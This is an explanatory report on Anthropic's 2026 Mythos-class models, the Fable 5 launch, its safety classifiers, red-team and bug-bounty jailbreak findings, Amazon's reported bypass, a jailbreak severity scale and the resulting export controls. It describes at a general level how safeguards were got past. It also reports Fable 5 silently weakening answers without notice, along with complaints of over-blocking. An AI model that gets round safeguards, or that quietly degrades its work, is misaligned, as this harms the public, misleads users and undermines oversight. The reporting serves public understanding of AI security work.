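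Officials in Washington were alarmed by the model but soon wanted to use it. Bloomberg reported on 14 April that the Treasury wanted access, and Amodei met senior White House officials later that week. On 13 May, 32 members of the House from both parties wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director about revisiting federal cybersecurity policy.

The bankers' meeting took place before the AI Security Institute published its results, so the public alarm began with Anthropic's own account. Anthropic had also presented the model as a matter of national power, writing in the Glasswing announcement that such abilities were a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and offering to help governments assess the risks. Officials who came to see Anthropic's models as strategic assets were partly accepting the company's own description of them.

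### A standard for later models

Before April, US law set no threshold for how good at hacking a model had to be before it was too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's decision set a standard by example. By May the company was writing of "Mythos-class" models, a category it defined by comparison with one product rather than by a test score. Outside testers could make the comparison because they had already measured that product. The AI Security Institute later judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level. The institute also found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June whose weights anyone can download, trailed the leading models, according to Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme.

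On 22 May Anthropic wrote that it was holding Mythos-class models back because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that might cause severe harm. On 28 May it said it expected to release them within weeks, once it had better safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed. It released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public on 9 June.

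Anthropic went from lacking safeguards to relying on them in only a week, although it may have been finishing work that was well advanced. It had told officials that Fable 5's underlying abilities were unsafe for the public without strong protection, so they did not need their own theory of why the model might be dangerous. Any report of a way around that protection was bound to alarm them.

The "Mythos-class" standard was too vague to settle how alarmed they should be. A jailbreak that only helped users find bugs would give them something many public models already offered. One that produced complete attacks on well-defended software would release the ability that Anthropic had tried to contain by withholding Mythos Preview. The standard covers both, so an official who relied on it could treat a minor failure of the safeguards as a major one.

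## The call for a slowdown and the filing to go public

In the first ten days of June 2026, Anthropic began the process of going public and published a paper on how the world might slow AI development. The paper warned that AI might improve too quickly to control. Amodei also asked the US government to take the power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's own. The share sale, however, depended on investors believing that AI would keep improving quickly.

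### From private funding to a public listing

Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round on 28 May and said its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $47 billion. The round valued the company at $965 billion, about two and a half times its February valuation of $380 billion (Quartz, 2026). Cloud companies had already committed about $15 billion of the round, including $5 billion from Amazon. Amazon therefore had a financial stake in Anthropic when its warning led to the June order.

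On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the document in which a company describes its finances and risks before selling shares in the United States. The filing gave the company "the option to go public" once regulators finished their review. Fiegerman (2026) noted in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* that Anthropic might now reach the stock market before OpenAI. Because the draft was confidential, members of the public debating Anthropic's motives in June could not check its finances.

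The public version followed on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, drew these figures from it:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $693 million |
| Cash flow from operations | −$1.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The net loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares and had to record the rise in their value as a loss. The business was close to breaking even.

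Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power bear more directly on whether it could afford to slow down. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that these commitments came to $518 billion and that the company largely could not cancel them. A month later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion, while the company had $131 billion on hand. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It could still stop training new models and use the computers to serve customers, but sales of its existing models would then have to cover the bills.

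Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, passing SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion at its debut. The shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). They closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

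### Who controls the company

The new shareholders got little say in how Anthropic is run. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the Trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

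Outside investors would therefore find it hard either to stop the founders from slowing down for safety or to make them slow down. Anyone else who had relied on Anthropic's warnings would also find it hard to force a slowdown. The listing left the decision mostly with the people who had loosened the safety pledge in February.

### What Anthropic told investors about the risks

The risk section of the filing runs to about 94 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, and called the warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings. They include "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had mentioned that danger only briefly, and had played down both the risk and its willingness to pay for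 safety in order to sound like a normal company.

Anthropic disclosed its estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue had come from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. It also warned that employees who had joined for its safety mission might leave if they came to think it was not living up to its values.

Anthropic told investors that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), an early October report on the prospectus, lists "Fable 5", "Mythos 5" and "export restrictions" as keywords, so the June order was evidently one of those actions. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reports that the company warned of "heightened scrutiny, political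 backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety. According to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), the company also raised the risk of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted", but did not name President Trump or his administration.

These warnings are poor evidence of why the Commerce Department acted in June. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly because investors may sue over one they left out. Anthropic also warned only that officials might single it out in future, not that they had already done so.

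The order threatened the share sale for a time. Semafor wrote that week that it is hard to take a company worth nearly $1 trillion public when one of its key products is off the market. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026). But the ban lasted less than three weeks, and by November investors were willing to pay far more for Anthropic than they had in May.

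### Evidence that AI was speeding up AI research

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's paper of 4 June, is about recursive self-improvement. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, write in it that AI systems cannot yet build their own successors without human help. They do not think this ability is inevitable, but they think it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Clark told Axios that the company wanted to "give people a sense of what's coming" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

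Part of their evidence is public. The software tasks that AI models can complete had been doubling in length about every four months, measured by how long the same work takes a person. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of 12 hours.

The rest came from inside Anthropic. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Favaro and Clark thought the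 true figure was somewhat lower.

Claude did best when somebody else had set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result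 did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

The evidence on judgement is much thinner. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The test favoured the models because the researcher had made a poor choice in every case. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

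An AI system that designs its own successor would have to choose research problems well, and the evidence is weakest for this ability. Favaro and Clark answer that great insights are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On that view, AI could speed up research a great deal without acquiring good judgement. They also admit that faster work in one place creates delays elsewhere, and that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported doubts about the larger claim that AI could soon improve itself. The internal figures show that AI was making Anthropic faster, but not that it was about to take over the work people still did.

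### The proposed slowdown and its conditions

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress might stall, which they think is unlikely. AI might do most of the research while people still choose its direction, which they think the evidence points to. Or AI might take over the research completely, and the rare faults in today's models could then grow as each model builds the next, until people lose control. A slowdown would give safety research and social institutions time to catch up.

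They ask only for the option of a slowdown, and they set demanding conditions for using it:

- Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would have to be able to verify that the others had really stopped.
- The agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

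If such a system existed, Anthropic would "expect" to slow down or pause when the other leading developers verifiably did so, though it did not promise to.

Verification is the hardest condition to meet. Developers can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and the chips have many other uses. Whoever cheated could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as proof that rivals can build inspection systems, but add that such systems took decades and that there will not be that much time for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control. In January, Amodei had dismissed a substantial slowdown partly because he saw no way to enforce one. Anthropic was now offering to help build the means of enforcement, though it had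 not yet shown that they would work.

Much as Kaplan had in February, Favaro and Clark reject stopping alone because another company would take the lead. They add that stopping alone would still not bring about the wider public deliberation they think is missing.

### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced, and each must choose whether to slow down or race. The scores below are invented and combine profit with safety. A company that races alone wins the market, but if both race, the danger rises for everyone.

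| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gains a point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. If only A stops racing, it drops to 0.

A law could take 3 points from any company caught racing. If inspectors catch every offender, a company that races alone gets 1 instead of 4, so both do better by slowing down. If inspectors catch only one offender in five, the expected penalty is 0.6 points, less than the one-point gain from racing, so the companies go back to racing. With this penalty, inspectors have to catch more than a third of offenders for the law to work.

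Anthropic's stated willingness to pause along with others implies that its own scores are different. It would have to value racing alone at less than 3, perhaps because it would share in any catastrophe. If every developer scored the outcomes this way, inspections would be enough without penalties. But Favaro and Clark call the incentive to cheat "enormous", so they evidently do not expect every rival to do so. They do not say what should happen to a developer that cheats.

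The example leaves out a company with a long lead, which could slow down for a while without losing it. Anthropic's February policy still requires a delay in one version of that situation. The example also leaves out partial measures. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that the company with the best model should bar itself from using that model for frontier research while giving everyone else access to it. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, but thinks a company that does should accept this rule. The rule would be a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than a full stop, and it gives a company acting alone an option besides racing and giving up. But rivals could use the model to overtake Anthropic, and the frontier would then move again unless the new leader accepted the same rule. Howard's plan would therefore need nearly as much cooperation as a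 pause.

### Power to block releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked on 10 June for binding regulation in the United States. In January he had wanted to begin with transparency laws, but he now thought the risks were clear enough to treat frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify as safe.

Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four areas:

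- cybersecurity
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could speed up the other three risks

The evaluator could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. If the tests pointed to an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

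Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four named risks and require officials to take account of the outside assessment. He also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but did not specify in the essay how this would work, such as through a right of appeal or a published standard of proof. Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models through a different mechanism.

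The essay and the slowdown paper deal with different stages of AI development. A government that can block a release can keep a dangerous model away from the public, but it may not be able to stop the developer from using that model in-house to build a stronger one. Favaro and Clark worried most about that process. Amodei's tests would cover automated research, but the penalty he described for failing them applied to release. He did not propose controls on training until the autumn.

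Anthropic published two policy frameworks with the essay, one on testing frontier models and one on job losses, and said it was prepared to back them with substantial funding, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

### Whether the share sale discredits the request

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, says that the share filing "prices the assumption that the machine never stops", while the slowdown paper suggests that the world may need to stop it. The essay nevertheless rejects the charge of hypocrisy.

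Anthropic's best defence is that a rule binding every developer would remove much of the conflict. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, but it keeps its market position if they stop too. Anthropic can therefore sincerely want a rule that it would be foolish to follow alone, just as a factory owner may support a pollution law without first shutting the factory. Verification also makes sincerity less important, because rivals would not have to trust Anthropic if they could inspect it.

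Anthropic would still have a conflict of interest under a universal pause, which would protect its market share but might reduce the growth its investors were paying for. A pause could also favour Anthropic by halting competition while the company was ahead, as it briefly was among public models in June. Anthropic could therefore gain or lose financially from a pause, depending on when it began and how long it lasted.

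The rule would also have to bind foreign companies. According to Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*, Anthropic warned investors that stricter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could help competitors in less regulated places. Amodei's testing law would cover American rivals, and he hoped allied democracies would adopt compatible standards, but neither step would bind China. The June paper's version of the slowdown is more complete but much harder to achieve.

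Anthropic's lobbying record gives critics another reason for doubt. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) noted that the company publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Amodei says he had mixed feelings about the first bill and that the evidence has since become stronger. That explanation fits his change of position in June, but he supported binding rules only after Anthropic had grown large enough to easily afford to comply with them.

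Anthropic's statements to investors are a better test of its sincerity than the dates of its announcements, because it had a legal duty not to mislead investors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, which matches the June paper. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company can plan for a race and still prefer that nobody run it, but Anthropic was asking for a way to stop the process on which, by its own account, its business would depend if no agreement came.

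## The release of Fable 5 and the dispute over its safeguards

On 9 June 2026, five days after its slowdown paper appeared, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Both use the same underlying model, so Fable 5 could do anything Mythos 5 can if someone removed its outer controls. Anthropic had spent two months explaining why it would not sell such abilities to the public, and its argument for selling Fable 5 depended on those controls.

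### One model in two forms

Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for members of Project Glasswing, who got it without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme to give selected biologists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on. For either model, Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens a customer sent and $50 for every million the model wrote back. Mythos Preview had cost two and a half times as much.

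The underlying model, Mythos 5, was at least as dangerous as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld. The UK's AI Security Institute judged early versions of Mythos 5 about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, according to findings Anthropic printed in the system card. The institute also tested models on a new simulated network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model completed all 23 steps, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 more consistently than any other. In Anthropic's Firefox test, which leaves out the browser's sandbox, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88% of attempts, compared with 71% for Mythos Preview and 9% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's best public model.

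Anthropic nevertheless placed the model in the lower of the two cyber risk tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The upper tier is for models that can run whole cyber operations alone and invent new methods of attack. The company said it had chosen to add safeguards because the model did so well in its tests. Anthropic had also relied on its own judgement when it decided to withhold Mythos Preview.

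### How the safeguards work

Besides training the model to refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic adds two checks. A small detector, called a probe, monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe detects something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a safety classifier, which is also a language model. The system uses the results of both to determine whether to block the answer.

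The checks cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier language models, and "distillation", which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. When they block an answer in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal and a reason, unless they have opted into the same switch to Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions.

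The switch to Opus 4.8 explains how Anthropic could say that Fable 5 gave hackers nothing new. If the checks catch every hacking request, a hacker using Fable 5 is really using Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the checks flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They took an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300 to do so, so the model had usually begun work before it was flagged. Nobody in the test was trying to evade the safeguards, as a real attacker would.

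Anthropic also looks for misuse after the fact. It began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. An attacker can split a job into many requests that each look harmless, and only a record of all of them would reveal the pattern. Businesses had to give up some privacy to use the model, although Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it.

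The company built much of this quickly. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This helps explain how safeguards it still lacked on 2 June were ready a week later. Anthropic also admitted making the classifiers broad so it could launch sooner, and said it would make them more precise afterwards.

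### The safety margin

Many requests about computer security could come from either a defender or an attacker. After the June dispute, Anthropic published the four classes into which its classifiers sort them:

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits; breaking into a network to test it; finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
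| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging; repairing known flaws; installing updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic calls the blocked requests in the lower two classes the "safety margin". A classifier cannot determine a user's intent, so its designers have to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks an answer.

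Suppose 10,000 people ask about computer security and 100 of them mean harm. A lenient classifier might stop 80 of the 100 and obstruct 50 honest users. A stricter one might stop 98 but obstruct 2,000 honest users. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why catching the last few harmful requests obstructs the most honest users. Anthropic chose a much wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

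A wide safety margin also makes it harder to say what counts as a failure. Someone who gets a blocked answer out of Fable 5 has bypassed the classifier, but the answer may be something Anthropic blocked only as a precaution. The company calls this a minor jailbreak. An outsider who sees only that the model refused and then complied cannot tell whether the answer was dangerous.

### What testers found before the release

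Anthropic announced that participants in a "bug bounty", which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without producing a universal jailbreak. The system card shows that most of this work was on Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards, rather than on Fable 5. The public contest on Opus 4.8 drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 attempts, none of which succeeded.

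Anthropic noted that participants in both contests could not automate their attacks on a large scale or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifier had blocked them. Real attackers would not face these restrictions. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back and try again, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards.

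Several outside firms also attacked the safeguards, mostly on the modified Opus 4.8. One, Trajectory Labs, found a way to exploit a Firefox flaw, but needed five days to adapt it to the final safeguards. Another spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed.

The AI Security Institute got further, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing period was short and it had to adapt its methods.

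Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by experts, but it never claimed they were perfect. It wanted to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. The tests support the claim that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than earlier Claude models. The headline figure also gave the impression that 1,000 hours of attack on this model had produced nothing, but the tests give less support to that.

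Jailbreak claims also came from outside the official tests. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied the result was a real jailbreak. This is probably the episode that The Next Web took for the source of the government's concern.

### Too strict, and secretly strict

The first public complaints were that Fable 5 refused too much. Anthropic had conceded at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". For example, it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8 because it no longer trusted a block limited to weapons topics. According to Kahn (2026), the cybersecurity experts who later opposed the export controls wrote that people in their field joked on launch day about how aggressive the protections were.

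The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objected more broadly that such guardrails, like the government's own controls, leave a few companies and agencies to decide who may use advanced AI and for what. It allowed that restricting Mythos Preview might have been right as a temporary step, but called for more money and attention for repairing weak systems.

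One restriction caused more anger than the rest because it was hidden from users. Fable 5 gave weaker help to people building frontier language models, for instance with the systems that train them, and showed no notice when it did so. A researcher could therefore have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could do.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic disclosed this restriction and how it worked. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Anthropic had left it out of the model's documentation. But according to the list of changes in the system card, an earlier version of the card had described it, so Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a document of more than 300 pages but did not notify users when it applied. Engadget and the Stimson Center also describe a silent switch to a weaker model. However, the list of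 changes suggests that the switch to Opus came only with the correction, and *Behold Mythos!* says that Fable 5 originally degraded its own answers.

Within about a day, Anthropic said it would keep the restriction but would now show users when it applied. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Anthropic updated the system card on 11 June to reflect the change.

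Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable 5 might help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. That concern is consistent with its slowdown paper. But Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, so the restriction also protected its business. Its own staff also kept using Mythos 5 in their research. Hiding the restriction was harder to defend than the restriction itself, and it weakened Anthropic's position just before the company needed officials to trust its account of how Fable 5's other safeguards worked.

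### What Amazon's researchers showed

In the days after the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They notified Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive then raised the matter with officials. According to Anthropic, the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

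Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models, and weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. If the classifier had blocked Amazon's requests in Anthropic's apps, they would have gone to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. The failure therefore gave the researchers little they could not have obtained anyway.

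Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, an outside expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, had reached a similar view before the company published the comparison. Moussouris runs the firm Luta Security, sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

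Moussouris wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. She said that their requests were the kind defenders make every day, and that they had needed several manual steps to turn the answers into test scripts. She did not consider this a bypass, because defenders must be able to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

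Her description sounds milder than Anthropic's because she mentions scripts that test repairs, while Anthropic mentions a demonstration of an exploit. These may be the same thing, since one way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw. Security work is hard to police because an attacker can learn how to exploit a flaw from the same code a defender uses to check the repair.

Moussouris also signed an open letter to the Commerce Secretary, organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. About 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many other models could do what Amazon had described. The letter shows how widely people in the field doubted the government's reasoning, but it is weak evidence about the report itself, because Moussouris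 believed she was the only outside expert who had read it and acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not.

Officials took the report as proof that users could get past the safeguards between the public and Mythos 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported, citing sources, that Amazon had shown how to reach parts of the model that threatened national security. Wong's *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* reported that a White House spokesperson called the jailbreak "very serious" and that the administration had made little of its reasoning public.

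Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things, but Nolan reported that officials still believed the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none passed the bar Mythos had set. That would explain why officials did not restrict GPT-5.5, but it justifies restricting Fable 5 only if the bypass unlocked abilities above that bar, and the administration has published nothing showing that it did.

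Officials objected to Anthropic's attitude as much as to the flaw. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company at first dismissed the problem and declined to act, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic could have handled the report badly even if the flaw was minor, so this dispute cannot settle how dangerous the flaw was.

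### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to measure a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after the government lifted the controls. It asks four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does the same technique work?
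- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique?

Assessors add the four scores to reach a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, however, they stop there and rate it informational, no matter how easy it is to find or use.

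Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have been very dangerous, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every security scanner already detects it.

The scale helps show where the two sides disagree about Amazon's finding. Anthropic's column below is based on its public statements and Moussouris's description. Because officials explained so little, the officials' column combines what they told reporters with the facts that best support their position.

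| Question | As Anthropic reads it | As officials read it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because weaker public models could do the same | Large, because the bypass opened part of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Narrow, because it unlocked one kind of routine defensive work | Possibly wide, because it worked on several flaws and might work on others |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low, because the researchers needed several manual steps | High, because the technique was simple and the model wrote one demonstration |
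| Discoverability | Of little importance if the technique yields nothing new | High, because Amazon found it within days of the launch |

Officials have a reasonable case on the last two questions, partly because of Anthropic's own statements. To reassure the government, the company stressed that the jailbreak was simple, but its own scale rates a simple technique as worse than a difficult one. The draft also lets assessors raise the level when no quick fix exists, and Moussouris had said the behaviour could not really be fixed.

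The dispute depends on the first row, because none of the rest matters if the capability gain is zero. Anthropic measures the gain by what Amazon obtained, and on that measure the evidence strongly favours Anthropic. Officials seem to have been worried about what someone else might obtain with the same technique. Anthropic's comparison cannot fully answer that worry. Amazon's examples were easy enough for weaker models, so they could not show whether the technique would also work on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. A better test would try the technique on those flaws.

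Amazon's technique may have been capable of something worse, but Fable 5 had separate blocks on building exploits, and Anthropic said the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. Stamos, who had not seen the report, also told Wong that the technique did not seem to have drawn out the skills that made Mythos famous. Judging by the published descriptions, the jailbreak the AI Security Institute developed before the launch looks more serious than Amazon's, because it sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. Anthropic disclosed that result in the system card on the day it released Fable 5.

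The scale is not neutral. Anthropic wrote the draft after officials had restricted its product, and on Anthropic's reading, the rule about zero gain would have classed Amazon's finding as merely informational. The rule is still sensible, since banning one model does little good if attackers can get the same help from another. But someone has to decide which rival models count as the baseline, and that baseline will keep rising as those models improve.

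### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic considered the bypass harmless but worked with the government to train a new safety classifier against it. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that still got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%. Both figures apply only to that technique and don't measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

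On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Amazon had got around. This does not quite contradict the officials, because a strong system can have one serious flaw, but it makes their description of Fable 5 as poorly protected harder to defend.

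Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Within days of Fable 5's return on 1 July, users complained that it restricted coding tasks more than before and blocked basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic responded that it would try over the following weeks to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately.

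Moussouris had been wrong to suggest that nobody could block the behaviour, but right about the drawbacks of blocking it. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while the flaws remain in the software for attackers to find. Anthropic itself classed the kind of work that Amazon's researchers had obtained as low-risk, which means it had widened the safety margin to cover requests it did not think dangerous. The company kept the basic arrangement and on 1 September released the next version of the model in the same two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

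## The export-control order of 12 June

Amazon's report reached the US government on Thursday 11 June 2026, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5. On Friday, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which no administration had ever used to restrict access to an AI model. As a result, no customer could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 by about 10 p.m. that day.

Most of what the public knows about those two days comes from officials and people close to Anthropic who spoke anonymously, and each side had reason to blame the other. The main documents are the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's statement and an official's later testimony to Congress.

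### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, already had a call scheduled with White House officials that Thursday on another subject. According to two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Nolan and a colleague, he mentioned the jailbreak and the officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the flaw in Fable 5 but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

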